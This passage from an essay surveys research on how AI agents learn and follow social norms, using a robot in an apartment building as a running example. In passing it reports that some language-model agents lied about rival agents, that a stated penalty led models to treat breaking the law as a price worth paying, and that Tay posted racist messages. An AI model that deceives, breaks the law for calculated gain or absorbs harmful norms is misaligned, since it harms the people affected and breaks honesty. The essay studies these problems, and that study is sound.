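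The result is less surprising given that Ren and colleagues designed the agents to look for norms, store them and plan around them. The agents' checks are better at keeping out contradictory norms than bad ones. An agent that has already accepted "do not greet the tenant" would reject "greet everyone" as a conflict, so whoever proposes a norm first has an advantage.

Bojja and E (2026), in *Learning to Behave*, found that normative messages alone were "cheap talk" to language-model agents, and that compliance improved when enforcement accompanied the messages. However, Okamoto, Erol and Erol tested twelve language models as purchasing chatbots and found that stating a penalty could lead the models to treat a legal obligation as a calculation that favoured breaking the law. A robot told that "propping the door open costs £20" may likewise treat the fine as a price.

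### Combining statements that conflict

Residents won't all give the robot the same answer. *A Formal Theory of Norms* (Olson, 2025) proposes a way to combine their answers that allows for unreliable speakers and vague claims. An act can be obligatory, optional or impermissible. Olson uses belief functions, which can assign weight to one of these answers, to a set of them, or to all three together when the learner doesn't know. Ordinary probability would divide all the weight among the three.

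In one example, you visit an island and want to know whether people have to wear shoes in public. Your friend Karli whispers in the library that you don't have to. She could mean that shoes are optional or impermissible, so her claim supports "optional or impermissible" without favouring either. She seems free to speak, so you give her claim a weight of 0.9 and leave 0.1 for "don't know". Later Demarcus, a barista whose boss has just scolded him, shouts at a customer to put shoes on. Because he is under pressure, you give "obligatory" only 0.3 and leave 0.7 for "don't know". Multiplying each of Karli's weights by each of Demarcus's gives four combinations.

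| | Demarcus: obligatory (0.3) | Demarcus: don't know (0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| **Karli: not obligatory (0.9)** | Contradiction, 0.27 | Not obligatory, 0.63 |
| **Karli: don't know (0.1)** | Obligatory, 0.03 | Don't know, 0.07 |

The rule discards the contradiction and divides the remaining weights by 0.73 so that they add up to 1. "Not obligatory" gets about 0.86, "obligatory" 0.04 and "don't know" 0.10. The 0.86 is direct support for "not obligatory", and adding the "don't know" weight gives 0.96, the most support it could have. Olson accepts a claim when the midpoint of these two figures is at least 0.9. Here it is 0.91, so you can take your shoes off.

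Olson suggests that a hearer set the weights by asking how often it would speak its own mind in the speaker's position. That is reasonable between people, but a robot that has never feared a boss may be bad at predicting what a barista will say in front of one.

A more serious problem is that the rule assumes a group believes whatever one of its members believes. It therefore treats disagreement as a sign that somebody is unreliable, when residents may simply disagree. Suppose five residents tell the robot that shutting the fire door is optional and four say it is obligatory, and the robot gives each a reliability of 0.9. The same calculation gives "optional" a value of about 0.91, which is enough for acceptance, although the residents are almost evenly split. The robot would do better to record that split.

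The rule also works only if the sources are independent. If ten neighbours each say that nobody should speak to the tenant, and the robot gives each claim a weight of 0.3, their combined weight is 0.97. If all ten are repeating one rumour, the combined weight should stay at 0.3. Olson's version ignores a statement it has already counted, but it counts the same rumour from ten people as ten different statements.

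### Rules from a shared institution

A group can avoid much of this by letting one source decide which behaviour is punishable. Hadfield and Weingast call such a source a classification institution. Ordinary members still do the punishing. The institution may be a court, a chief or a council of elders. It can also be entirely implicit, in which case a newcomer can learn the classification only by watching what people punish or by asking them.

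In their theory, the main problem for a group is getting members to punish the same things, since people who expect punishment will comply. Suppose a resident gains 4 by leaving her bicycle in the hall and loses 1 for each neighbour who objects. Each of her six neighbours will bother to object to only one kind of clutter. If all six object to bicycles, she loses 6 and moves hers. If two object to bicycles, two to prams and two to umbrellas, she loses only 2 and leaves it there, and the owners of prams and umbrellas reason the same way. The neighbours make the same effort in both cases, but only in the first does it get anyone to clear the hall of their things.

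This is why Hadfield and Weingast hold that a group's classification must be unique. People still belong to many groups with different rules, so something must settle which rules apply where. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay gives the example of American religious groups, which may shun members who dress immodestly but may not physically abuse children. Small groups can settle such matters by talking, but larger and more varied groups have more gaps and disputes, which creates demand for an identifiable authority. Hadfield and Weingast argue that such an authority can coordinate punishment only if its rulings are, among other things, stable, general, clear and neutral.

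When an institution lists its norms, agents can learn from some of the omissions. If the house committee's list is complete and doesn't mention coffee, the robot can conclude that nobody will punish it for working through the break. The committee could also move everyone to the left of the stairs on a set date, much as Sweden switched the side of the road people drove on. The list would also settle whether residents may prop the fire door open, provided that they treat it as authoritative. If the committee forbids propping the door open and nobody objects when people do it, the list has failed to coordinate punishment, even though every resident can recite the rule. The committee is also unlikely to write down the norm of shunning the tenant, so a robot that read only the list might never learn that greeting the tenant would violate a norm.

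A newcomer therefore has to find out which authority the group follows. *Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024) describes a component for language-model agents that does this. At each step, the agent predicts whether the community and each candidate institution would criticise a possible action. It gives more weight to institutions whose judgements match the community's criticism. If, for example, it halved an institution's weight after each mismatch, four mismatches would leave a sixteenth of the original weight. The agent then avoids actions that the highest-weighted institutions would condemn.

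The test took place in a simulated farming village with five crops, where one or more "chieftains" announced at the start of each time step which crop to harvest. In one experiment, the only chieftain had no authority. The villagers harvested a different crop and criticised anyone who obeyed. A newcomer with the module wrongly followed the chieftain when it had one villager to learn from, but almost never did when it had five. A newcomer without the module often kept obeying despite the criticism. In the other experiment, the villagers followed one of several chieftains, and the newcomer with the module made the right choice at least 90 per cent of the time.

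Sarkar and colleagues ran only three trials per setting. Fixed programs controlled the villagers, who all agreed and criticised openly. A harder case would be a building where half the residents follow the committee and half follow the caretaker. No single institution would then predict the criticism well, and an agent might be right to conclude that the building has no common authority.

### Whether everyone has to know that everyone knows

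Hadfield and Weingast describe the institution's classification as common knowledge. Lewis also required conventions to be common knowledge, which is a strong requirement because everyone must know something, know that everyone else knows it, and so on without end.

The philosopher Tyler Burge objected in 1975 that people can follow a convention without knowing that an alternative would have served as well. For example, an isolated community might think its language is the only possible one. Another objection is that large groups hardly ever have common knowledge. In 2008 the economist Ken Binmore concluded that definitions of everyday conventions should leave it out.

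A puzzle by Ariel Rubinstein (1989) suggests that coordination without common knowledge can fail completely. Two players gain from a bold action only if conditions are right and both take it. One of them learns that conditions are right, and their computers then exchange automatic confirmations, any of which may get lost. However many get through, the player whose computer sent the last one can't be sure it arrived. Rubinstein proved that rational players in this game never take the bold action. He found this paradoxical, since most people would surely act after a dozen confirmations. Binmore argued that the result depends on an unnecessary simplifying assumption.

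A simpler case suggests that expectations are enough to keep a norm going. Two neighbours are each deciding whether to object to bicycles in the hall. Objecting together is worth 1 to each, objecting alone costs 2, and saying nothing is worth 0. If $q$ is the probability that the other will object, objecting is worth

$$q-2(1-q)=3q-2$$

so it pays when $q$ is above two thirds. Now the committee pushes a private note under each door, and each neighbour has a 90 per cent chance of reading it. If everyone who reads it objects, each reader puts $q$ at 0.9 and expects to gain 0.7. Neither is certain that the other has read the note, and they don't need to be.

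But if each reader expects the other to say nothing, saying nothing is also the best reply, and the private notes don't determine which expectation the readers form. A public announcement works better because each neighbour sees the other listening and can guess what the other now expects. Common knowledge, or something close to it, is therefore most useful for starting a norm or switching to a new one. A norm can also begin without an announcement, as Muldoon, Lisciandra and colleagues show with the standing ovation. People stand when their expectations about others standing are met, without anyone having to tell them the rule.

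The robot usually needs only expectations about what the next person on the stairs will do. It needs more to help change a rule, because if only the robots receive the message about moving to the left, they will all collide with residents on Monday morning.

### False signals

Every channel an agent learns norms from can mislead it. Residents may shut the fire door only because a camera is recording them, and a rival company could have its robots behave oddly in front of a newcomer. People also make false complaints, repeat rumours and post notices on behalf of committees that no longer exist.

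A speaker can mislead without intending to. In a sample conversation from Sarkar and colleagues' village, the newcomer told the others that the elders had taught them to diversify their crops. The others agreed, but all four then harvested bananas. A learner that only listened would have recorded a norm of crop diversity, and would have needed to watch the harvest to notice that nobody followed it.

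Comparing channels helps only if they can't all go wrong for the same reason. Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that the back lift is or isn't off limits. It then finds a notice forbidding robots to use the lift, and a resident tells it to keep out. If the notice and the resident's instruction are each four times as likely when the rule is real as when it isn't, and they are independent, the probability that the rule is real rises to 94 per cent. If the resident was only repeating the notice, the probability rises to just 80 per cent, and someone who forged the notice would have misled both her and the robot.

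It also helps to ask who would gain from a false signal. The agents that lied about their marketing rivals reported mostly real offences at the lake, where they gained more from telling the truth. A resident who complains that robots block the stretcher route probably wants the route clear, but one who wants the shunned tenant's flat has a reason to tell newcomers that everybody avoids that tenant.

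## Whether conformity can be a goal in itself

A robot that has worked out a norm still needs a reason to follow it. It may conform as a means to another goal, for example by keeping right to prevent collisions, avoiding a lift in case the lift is faulty, or staying quiet at night to prevent complaints. It could also value agreement with the group for its own sake, which would make conformity one of its final goals.

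### A test for final goals

To tell whether conformity is a goal in itself or a means to something else, we can ask whether the agent would still conform if nothing else depended on it. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* describes a graded version of this test. Most people comply with norms from mixed motives, and the more their compliance varies with outside rewards, the less intrinsic their motivation is.

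The difference is easy to write into an agent's objective. Let $R(a)$ be the task reward that an agent expects from action $a$, including the effects of anything other people do in response. Let $m(a)$ be the share of others who do $a$. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

$$U(a)=R(a)+w\,m(a)$$

The weight $w$ is above zero if conformity is a final goal and zero if it is only a means, in which case other people's behaviour matters only through $R$.

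Suppose that 90 per cent of the robots in a building wait two seconds before entering the lift. A robot loses 1 point for the time it spends waiting. During the day, a robot that doesn't wait has a 40 per cent chance of receiving a complaint and losing 5 points, so it loses 2 points on average. Any robot would therefore wait. At three in the morning there is nobody to complain, and a robot that gives conformity no weight ($w=0$) stops waiting. A robot with $w=2$ gets $2 \times 0.9 - 1 = 0.8$ from waiting and $2 \times 0.1 = 0.2$ from hurrying, so it still waits.

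The simulated players in *Punish and Voice* also combine the two kinds of motive. Their chance of cooperating in a public goods game depends partly on instrumental calculation and partly on the norm's salience, which changes with the behaviour they observe.

In this test, a habit can look like a goal. A robot that learned to wait during the day might also wait at night because its training never distinguished day from night. The same problem arises with animals. Female fruit flies that watch other females mate with males of a certain colour come to prefer that colour, and the preference spreads into a local tradition. *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals* asks whether this is enough to make the flies normative creatures. Their copying doesn't show that a fly wants to agree with other flies.

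An agent with the goal of conforming should also be resourceful in pursuing it. Unlike a robot with only the habit, it would want to know if the other robots began waiting for three seconds, and it might ask them or go out of its way to watch them.

### Agents that punish what their group punishes

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) made conformity a goal in itself for part of their agents' behaviour. They gave each agent an extra reward for punishing what its group punished.

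In one of their two games, sixteen agents live among patches of red, green and blue berries, which they can eat or replant in another colour. Every berry is worth 1 point, except that half the agents get 2 points for red and the other half get 2 points for green. A colour grows faster the more patches it fills, so the group does best by settling on one. But planting takes time away from eating, so each agent earns more by leaving it to the others. An agent takes on the colour of the berry it last planted and tends to turn grey when it eats, which makes free riders easy to spot.

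Agents can zap each other. The first zap freezes its target for 25 steps. A second zap within 50 steps deducts 10 points from the target and removes it from the game for a while.

Each agent uses a record of all the zaps in the group to train a classifier that predicts whether the group would punish a given agent. It gains 0.2 points for zapping an agent that the classifier marks for punishment, and loses 0.4 for zapping any other agent. Agreeing with the group about whom to punish therefore earns a fifth as many points as an ordinary berry.

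By the test above, these agents have a final goal of enforcing the group's norms but not of complying with them. They get no reward for planting the approved colour, and do so only because other agents would zap them if they didn't. If zaps stopped hurting, they would have no reason to comply, but they would still gain by punishing those who didn't. The reward for punishing also depends on each agent's own prediction, so an agent with a faulty classifier could earn it by punishing something that nobody else minds.

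Vinitsky and colleagues ran the berry game 20 times. With the extra reward, the leading colour filled more than half the patches on average, and the agents earned more in total than agents without it, even counting the penalties for zaps. They didn't zap noticeably more or less often, so the improvement must have come from whom they zapped. The extra reward also helped agents in the second game, where they had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up.

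The researchers froze the classifiers partway through training because, in the pollution game, the gains faded if the classifiers kept learning. One explanation they suggest is that once punishment has suppressed a behaviour, the classifier gets no more examples of it and loses what it had learned about the group's disapproval.

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) studied rules that have no purpose. Their agents had to learn not to eat a poisonous berry, which was difficult because the berry made them ill only after a delay. The agents learned this better when eating the berry was taboo, meaning that other agents punished it. When the researchers added a second taboo, on a harmless berry, the group's overall returns improved further.

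The explanation is that a pointless rule can help agents learn to enforce and comply with norms in general. Suppose that two in every hundred encounters are with an agent that has eaten poison, and the second taboo adds eight more with agents that have eaten the harmless berry. The agents then get five times as much practice at punishing. Unlike Vinitsky and colleagues' agents, these agents didn't have to discover what counted as an offence, because the researchers had specified it by hand.

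Punishment gave the agents an ordinary reason to avoid the harmless berry, even though nobody gains directly from avoiding it. The result therefore doesn't clearly favour agents that conform for conformity's sake. The benefit also came from learning, so it may not last once the agents have nothing left to learn.

In both studies, researchers chose the rewards. Several members of the two teams have since proposed a theory of norms that doesn't use rewards.

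### Doing what someone like me would do

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues first presented the theory in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) and revised it in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026). They suggest that an agent decides how to act by asking what kind of situation it is in, what kind of person it is, and what such a person does in such a situation. It predicts the answer, much as a language model predicts how a text continues, and then does what it has predicted. The theory is meant to describe people as well as machines.

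In the 2026 paper's example, Alice sees an apple and a banana. She remembers that she is hungry and likes apples, so the most likely continuation is that she eats the apple, and she does. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she probably eats the banana. A memory that eating apples is forbidden would have a similar effect, but in many more situations. The model never contains a number for how much Alice wants either fruit.

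Leibo and colleagues use precedent instead of a weight on conformity. An agent is sensitive to a convention if replacing its memories of people doing A with memories of people doing B makes it more likely to do B, and the more memories are replaced, the more likely B becomes. Sanctions also work as information. If someone tells a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately, the prime minister doesn't suffer, but the friend learns something about how prime ministers should behave.

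If the theory is right, it may make little sense to ask whether such an agent conforms as a means or as a final goal, because even a goal is just another part of the context. An agent that reads "the goal is to maximize quarterly profits" will pursue profit because doing so continues the pattern. Leibo and colleagues regard weighing costs and benefits as itself a norm, which some communities teach and enforce. For example, economists reject papers that violate the standard axioms of rational choice.

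They list the models of Vinitsky and Köster among the accounts that theirs should replace, and argue that theirs is simpler. It requires only prediction, whereas the older models require an agent that maximises rewards and a researcher to specify those rewards. The difference seems smaller than they suggest. A language model learns to predict from a vast amount of text by people pursuing goals, so the training data contains much of what the researcher no longer specifies. The theory's main claims about groups, that they tend to keep their norms and that newcomers adopt them, are also still conjectures.

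We can measure how much an agent will give up to match others without knowing how it makes decisions. An agent that only predicts could behave exactly as if it had a large $w$.

### Voting on a piece of fruit

*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models conform when there is no right answer. The model reads that it is one of 20 people in a meeting who must decide by majority vote whether to display an apple or a banana in a room. It also reads that it privately prefers one fruit and that the people it asked prefer the other, and then it votes.

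The ballot is secret in one version, while in the other everyone will see the model's name and vote. Only one sentence differs between the two, so a difference in how often the model changes its vote should reflect social pressure. The researchers also tried several other variations, with 120 runs for each version.

| What the researchers changed | Models that conformed more |
|---|---|
| The ballot was named instead of secret | 4 of 6 |
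| The vote would count in a performance review | 5 of 6 |
| The model would go on working with the others | 4 of 6 |
| The others had seen the room and its lighting | 5 of 6 |

The first three changes add social pressure, and the last makes the others' opinions stronger evidence. GPT-5.1 did not respond to the named ballot but responded strongly to the performance review. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest Llama model in the test, did not respond to any of the changes. Llama 3.1 70B already conformed every time on a named ballot, so the prospect of working together again could not raise its conformity rate.

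Bito and colleagues conclude that up to five of the six models show normative conformity. In Deutsch and Gerard's sense, this is conformity for the sake of acceptance, so it is a means to acceptance rather than a goal in itself. An agent that valued agreement for its own sake would have the same reason to vote with the others on a secret ballot as on a public one, so the gap between the two ballots does not measure a final goal. Conformity on the secret ballot would be better evidence of one, but a considerate voter might also conform there because the others want the banana.

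It isn't clear that the models conformed as a means to some other goal either, since no colleagues would see the vote and there was no performance review. A simpler explanation is that people who expect a review often go along with their colleagues, and the models had learned this pattern from text. Leibo and colleagues' theory predicts roughly this.

Another of the experiments supports this reading. Each of six models read a record of past meetings in which a large majority sided with a speaker in a green shirt, and then read the opinion of a different person, also in green. Three models conformed more to this person than to one in yellow, one did the opposite, and two conformed to neither. Agreeing with someone because of a green shirt serves no obvious goal, but a model could easily come to associate the colour with speakers the majority agrees with.

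The researchers also compared how the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B changed when the ballot was named and when the others had seen the room. In roughly the first 25 of the model's layers, its successive stages of processing, the two changes pointed in different directions. Bito and colleagues take this as a sign that the two kinds of conformity may work differently inside the model. But the two prompts also contain different words, which alone would make activity in the early layers differ.

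The results are fairly rough. Three of the six models ran at a setting that makes them give nearly the same answer every time, so running a prompt 120 times gives little more information than running it a few times. All six are also well behind current models.

People don't seem to match others purely for the sake of it either. In *How conformity can lead to polarised social behaviour*, Panizza, Vostroknutov and Coricelli (2021) had participants choose whether to give up money to raise or lower a stranger's earnings. Some participants then predicted the choices of an extremely generous or extremely spiteful agent, which was a computer, a person or a group, before choosing again themselves. If people imitated automatically, it wouldn't matter whether they had watched a human or a computer. From data on 369 participants, Panizza and colleagues concluded that people moved towards the agent mainly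 because of what they thought others expected. Most of them either assumed that the experimenters wanted them to change or learned that other people followed the norm closely.

In a more direct test of a language model, matching the others would put the model at a disadvantage, its choice would be secret, and it could find out what the others do only by taking some unusual step. If the model took that step unprompted and then matched the others despite the disadvantage, it would be behaving as if conformity were a goal in itself.

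### Why a designer might want the goal

A designer could also deliberately make an agent value conformity for its own sake, and could do so for entirely practical reasons. Similarly, parents may raise a child to value honesty for its own sake partly because honest people do better in life.

One practical reason to conform is predictability. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* links people's reactions to norms with a general liking for the familiar. Familiar behaviour makes people feel better, and they tend to be friendlier to whoever is doing it, while unexpected behaviour makes them uneasy. A robot that behaves as the residents do should therefore be easier to live with.

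But a robot can be predictable without conforming. If it always sounds a short tone before turning a corner, the residents will soon know what to expect, even though none of them does this. The argument from predictability is stronger when applied to the robot's motives. A robot that conforms only when it benefits from doing so will stop whenever it calculates that nobody will notice, so the residents would have to predict its calculations. They wouldn't have to if the robot had a fixed preference for conforming.

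A second reason is caution in unfamiliar situations. Leibo and colleagues cite research on the Hadza, a people who hunt with bows. Expert bow makers didn't know some of the trade-offs in their own designs, and many explained their choices by saying this was the Hadza way. Yet the Hadza get most of their meat with these bows. A newcomer who redesigned the bow from first principles might well make a worse one.

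Suppose the residents never put parcels on a certain shelf, and the delivery robot assigns a 10 per cent probability to their avoiding an accident that would lose it 30 points. Using the shelf then has an expected loss of 3 points, so the robot should avoid it unless it would gain more than that. A conformity weight of 3 would have about the same effect. But if the robot inspects the shelf and finds it safe, the expected loss drops to zero, while the conformity weight stays at 3. Caution therefore supports conforming as a means of avoiding accidents, and only while the robot doesn't know whether the shelf is safe.

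The best argument for making conformity a final goal is that it helps maintain arrangements that benefit everyone. Suppose that 50 robots take turns clearing a shared charging area. A robot gains 1 point by skipping its turn, and each skipped turn takes 0.05 points from every robot. If they all skip, each gains 1 point and loses 2.5. But a robot that skips alone gains 0.95 points overall, so robots that care only about their own rewards will all skip unless someone catches them. If each robot also has a conformity weight of 1, and all the others take their turns, it loses more by standing out than it gains by skipping, so nobody has to watch the charging area.

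The same weight on matching would also keep the robots in the bad arrangement, where they all skip their turns. A robot that cleared the area would lose time and also lose what it gains from matching the others.

### Nothing to agree on

The charging area illustrates a general problem. If every agent wants only to match the others, any uniform practice will satisfy them all. With $R=0$, an agent gets $w$ whether everyone takes turns, everyone skips or everyone spins on the spot, so the goal gives no reason to prefer one of these over another. It also gives the agents nothing to start from. They are like a group of friends who each want to go to whichever restaurant the others choose.

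In practice, such a group will probably settle on a norm by accident. Oldenburg and Tan's learners, which assumed that a shared set of norms already existed, ended up with a rule against moving while facing east. Vinitsky and colleagues describe a bandwagon effect, in which their agents magnified weak patterns that arose by chance early in training.

An obvious reply is that no designer would make conformity an agent's only goal. The task reward favours some practices over others, and most of the residents have their own reasons for what they do, so a robot that matches them adopts a practice that already serves some purpose. An agent that doesn't care which practice it follows is ideal where any uniform practice would do, as on the stairs.

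This reply works as long as conformers are a minority. Suppose that 100 agents vote on a rule, but only ten have a view of their own, and these ten split six to four. If the other 90 follow the majority of the ten, the rule passes by 96 votes to 4. An outsider might take this for overwhelming support, although it rests on a margin of two votes among the ten. As more agents adopt conformity as a goal, agreement becomes easier to reach and less informative.

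### Getting stuck with a worse practice

Even when agents know that one practice is better than another, a preference for matching can keep them from adopting it. Suppose that everyone follows practice A, and that practice B is better by 1 point. An agent also gains $w$ times the share of others doing as it does. If a share $x$ of the others has moved to B, the agent gets $w(1-x)$ from staying with A and $1+wx$ from switching. Switching is better when

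$$1+wx>w(1-x),\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad x>\frac{w-1}{2w}$$

| Weight on matching ($w$) | Share that must switch first |
|---|---|
| 1 or less | None |
| 1.5 | 17% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 5 | 40% |
| 10 | 45% |

An agent that gives conformity a weight of 1 or less will switch from A to B even if nobody else has. Above that, it waits for others, and if every agent has the same weight, nobody switches first, so they can all stay with A for ever even though they all prefer B. As the weight grows, the share of others who must switch before the agent does approaches one half, because the advantage of B matters less and the agent joins whichever side is larger.

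Differences between agents help a population switch. Suppose that 20 per cent of the population has a weight below 1, 30 per cent has a weight of 1.5 and the remaining half has a weight of 5. The first group switches on its own, which is enough to bring over the second. Together they make up half the population, which is enough to bring over the third. Copies of a single model would probably all have about the same weight, so they could get stuck where a more varied population would not.

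In some runs of Vinitsky and colleagues' berry game, the agents happened to plant blue berries early on and punish those that didn't help, and the group then settled on blue. A blue berry is worth 1 point to everyone. A red one is worth 2 points to half the agents and 1 to the rest, so a field of red would have been better for half of them and no worse for the others. These agents had a preference only about whom to punish, so it seems that agents can get stuck on a worse norm without valuing compliance itself.

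Machines could also keep a practice that people have given up. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* discusses robots that learn norms from texts such as children's stories, which may reflect outdated ideas about parenting. A preference for matching could make this worse if the robots count each other. Suppose that every resident of a building moves from A to B, but two thirds of those a robot encounters are other robots still following A. With a weight of 5, the robots switch only if more than 40 per cent of those they encounter follow B. They see only 33 per cent, so they stay with A.

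The natural reply is to keep the weight small. If B is better by $d$ points instead of 1, the threshold becomes $(w-d)/(2w)$, and an agent switches alone whenever $d > w$. A robot with a weight of 2 would put up with a slightly inefficient queue but refuse to join a practice it regarded as 10 points worse than the alternative. This seems sensible for a conformist, but it requires the robot's other goals to include avoiding the harm. If the shunned tenant's feelings don't count in $R$, even a very small weight on matching will make the robot shun him.

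### "Others do it" as a reason

Suppose the residents begin to greet the tenant, and one of them does so only because the others do. She is doing the right thing, but her reason has nothing to do with him, and she would go back to snubbing him if they did. A robot with conformity as its final goal would treat every moral matter the way she treats this one. It might never do anything wrong in a decent building, but it would have no objection to moving to a cruel one. A relativist could answer that the group's agreement makes an act right, but the robot would still be following its neighbours' behaviour, which can differ from what they have agreed.

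A more promising reply is that an agent could want to conform only to principles that it finds just. In *Conformity Preferences and the Rawlsian Sense of Justice*, Cecchini Manara, Faillo and Sacconi develop this idea from Rawls, who thought that people willingly act on principles they regard as fair when they believe that others will too. This differs from Bicchieri's account of social norms because the content of the norm matters. On their view, people conform because they would have agreed to the principle without knowing what position they would occupy.

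In their model, player $i$'s utility is

$$V_i=u_i+\lambda F,\qquad\text{where conformity is to the principle}\qquad T=\prod_j(u_j-d_j)$$

Here $u_j$ is what player $j$ receives and $d_j$ is what $j$ would have without an agreement. $T$ multiplies everyone's gains together, so it is largest when the gains are shared fairly. The number $\lambda$ is the strength of the player's sense of justice. $F$ combines two scores between 0 and 1. The first is for how well the player promotes $T$, given what she expects the others to do, and the second is for how well she expects them to promote it in return.

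For example, in an experiment by Sacconi and Faillo, two active players share €12 with a third, who has no say. Each active player takes €3, €4 or €6, and the third gets what is left. Suppose that each would have nothing without an agreement, and that one active player expects the other to take €4. If she also takes €4, $T$ is $4\times4\times4=64$. It is 60 if she takes €3 and 48 if she takes €6. Her score is therefore 1 for taking €4, 0.75 for €3 and 0 for €6. Taking €6 would earn her €2 more than the equal split. If $F$ is 1 when both players conform and 0 when either fails to, she takes €4 when $\lambda$ is above 2. If she expects the other player to take €6, her sense of justice adds nothing and she takes €6 too.

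Participants first played the game, then agreed on a rule in new groups, and then played again, free to ignore what they had agreed. Of the 64 who had agreed on equal shares, 43 kept to the rule, and they generally expected their partners to do the same. Twenty-two people who had taken €6 at first took only €4 after agreeing to equal shares.

However, another 30 participants had agreed that the active players should take everything, and 29 of them kept to that rule. That rule gives $T$ a value of $6\times6\times0=0$, the lowest possible when nobody loses money. Those 29 had an obvious selfish reason to comply, so their behaviour isn't a fair test of the model. But their choice of rule shows that people can agree on a principle that leaves someone with nothing.

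In a later experiment by Faillo, Ottone and Sacconi, players who had agreed on a rule, almost always equal shares, took an equal share more often than players in a comparison group that made no agreement. Players complied less when one member of the group had made the agreement with other people, whether or not the rest knew which rule that member had chosen. Players' choices depended more on what they expected others to do than on what they believed was right. These results suggest that trust in particular partners influenced players at least as much as commitment to a principle did.

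The model meets the objections quite well. It isn't empty, because $T$ ranks some uniform practices above others. It also gives a better reason for acting than "others do it". The player acts because the principle is fair, and other people's behaviour is only a condition on her willingness to follow it when doing so leaves her worse off.

That condition is a problem in the apartment building case. The tenant's interests count towards $T$, so a robot with these preferences doesn't want to join in the shunning. But it can see that nearly all the tenant's neighbours treat him unfairly, so it can't expect them to conform to $T$ in return. $F$ falls towards zero, and the robot's sense of justice no longer gives it a reason to bring him his parcels. It needs a reason that doesn't depend on what the neighbours do, such as the fact that the parcels are his.

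## Safeguards against learning bad norms

The shunned tenant is a hard case because the robot's evidence about the norm is accurate. Nearly everyone avoids him, neighbours frown at anyone who greets him, and if the robot asks, they tell it to leave him alone. A robot that reads behaviour, sanctions and statements better will only learn sooner that the neighbours expect it to shun him. To avoid joining in, it needs a standard it didn't learn from them, or some way for others to correct it.

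### Why learning from others may not be enough

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations with Twitter users. It soon posted racist and misogynistic messages, and Microsoft took it down within a day. Olson uses Tay to illustrate a weakness in every system that takes its norms entirely from other people, including his own method of combining statements with belief functions. If people tell such a system that murder is fine, it will accept that. His argument doesn't depend on Tay, which is an imperfect example because users could get it to repeat their words, and a program can repeat a slur without learning any norm.

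The argument starts from the difference between true belief and knowledge. In a story that Olson takes from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, Gullible Joe believes whatever people tell him. His friends tell him as a joke that the moon is made of cheese, and it turns out that it is. Joe's belief is true, but it isn't knowledge, because he would have believed his friends even if they had been wrong. A scientist who had tested the moon with instruments would know, because the instruments would have given a different result if the moon were rock.

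Suppose people train a robot to believe that harming others is wrong, which Olson assumes is objectively true. The trainers could easily have been joking, tired or malicious and taught the robot the opposite, and it would have believed them. Its belief is therefore true only by luck, so the robot doesn't have moral knowledge.

A robot can check a claim about the moon by looking at the moon, but it can't check a moral claim this way because it has no sensor for wrongness. Nor can it derive a moral conclusion from facts alone, because of the is-ought gap. Olson concludes that an agent can justify a norm only by appealing to a more basic one, and that this chain has to end in moral axioms, which the agent accepts without further proof.

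The argument depends on how easily the trainers could have taught the robot something false. Anonymous Twitter users could easily have done so, but a carefully chosen panel would be less likely to. Most people know about ancient Rome only because others told them, and they would know very little history if the mere possibility of a lie ruled out knowledge. A learner that checks which speakers are reliable is also less gullible than Joe. A relativist like Harman would object to an earlier step, the assumption that some norms are objectively true.

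Still, the argument fits the tenant's case well, because the robot would have come to believe that it should shun him whether or not he deserved it.

### Checking a learned norm against axioms

In Olson's proposal, the robot continues to learn what its group believes, but before it adopts a norm, it tries to prove a verdict on the act from its axioms and its knowledge of the world. If it finds a proof, it follows that verdict; otherwise, it adopts the group's norm.

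For example, the axiom "harming someone is impermissible" and the fact "driving drunk harms people" together prove that driving drunk is impermissible, whatever the group thinks. In a video game where crashes hurt nobody, the second premise is false and the proof fails. The same axioms can therefore lead to different rules in different circumstances.

Olson's formula for this rule is looser than the description. It lets the agent adopt a group's verdict whenever the agent can't prove that verdict. An agent that had proved harming to be impermissible could also adopt "harming is obligatory", because it has no proof of that. To work as a filter, the rule has to reject any verdict that conflicts with what the agent has proved.

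The drunk-driving proof also treats a risk as a certainty. Most drunk drivers get home without hitting anyone, and sober drivers sometimes kill people. The axiom doesn't specify how likely an act must be to hurt people before it counts as harming them, so somebody has to decide.

### The inverted world

Olson tested the filter with a task from research on moral development. Psychologists have found that people tend to change their verdict on a breach of convention if an authority permits it, but not on a moral wrong such as hitting someone. A program with good safeguards should do the same.

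The test used 109 acts from earlier psychological studies, 34 of them moral and 75 conventional. The program learned the usual norms for these acts in the "normal world" and the reverse in the "inverted world", for example that people ought to hit each other, eat with their fingers and talk back to their teachers. Olson ran the program with and without seven axioms. Six forbid harming people, lying, breaking agreements, acting unfairly, restricting someone's freedom and keeping people from resources they need. The seventh requires helping others.

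| World | Acts | Correct without axioms | Correct with axioms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | All 109 | 109 | 109 |
| Inverted | 34 moral | 0 | 28 |
| Inverted | 75 conventional | 75 | 74 |

For conventional acts in the inverted world, the correct response was to adopt the reversed rule, since a newcomer should adapt to local manners. The program's one mistake was refusing to talk back to teachers, because its knowledge base linked talking back to harm.

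The axioms worked far better for prohibitions than for duties. The program gave the right verdict on all 27 acts covered by a prohibition, but on only one of the seven covered by the duty to help. This is because a ban on harming people forbids every way of harming them, including hitting, whereas a duty to help people doesn't imply that any particular way of helping is required. The filter therefore can't block a norm such as "you should not help someone who is injured".

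Without the axioms, the program was bound to score zero, because that version accepts whatever it is told. The score of 28 depended on Olson's preparation. He added 120 facts and 20 rules to a large existing knowledge base, and gave the program the questions in logical notation instead of English. Where the earlier studies disagreed about whether an act was moral or conventional, he chose the label that fitted the axioms. The experiment shows that the filter can work when the program has the right facts, but it doesn't show how often the program would have them in an unfamiliar building.

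### The filter in the apartment building

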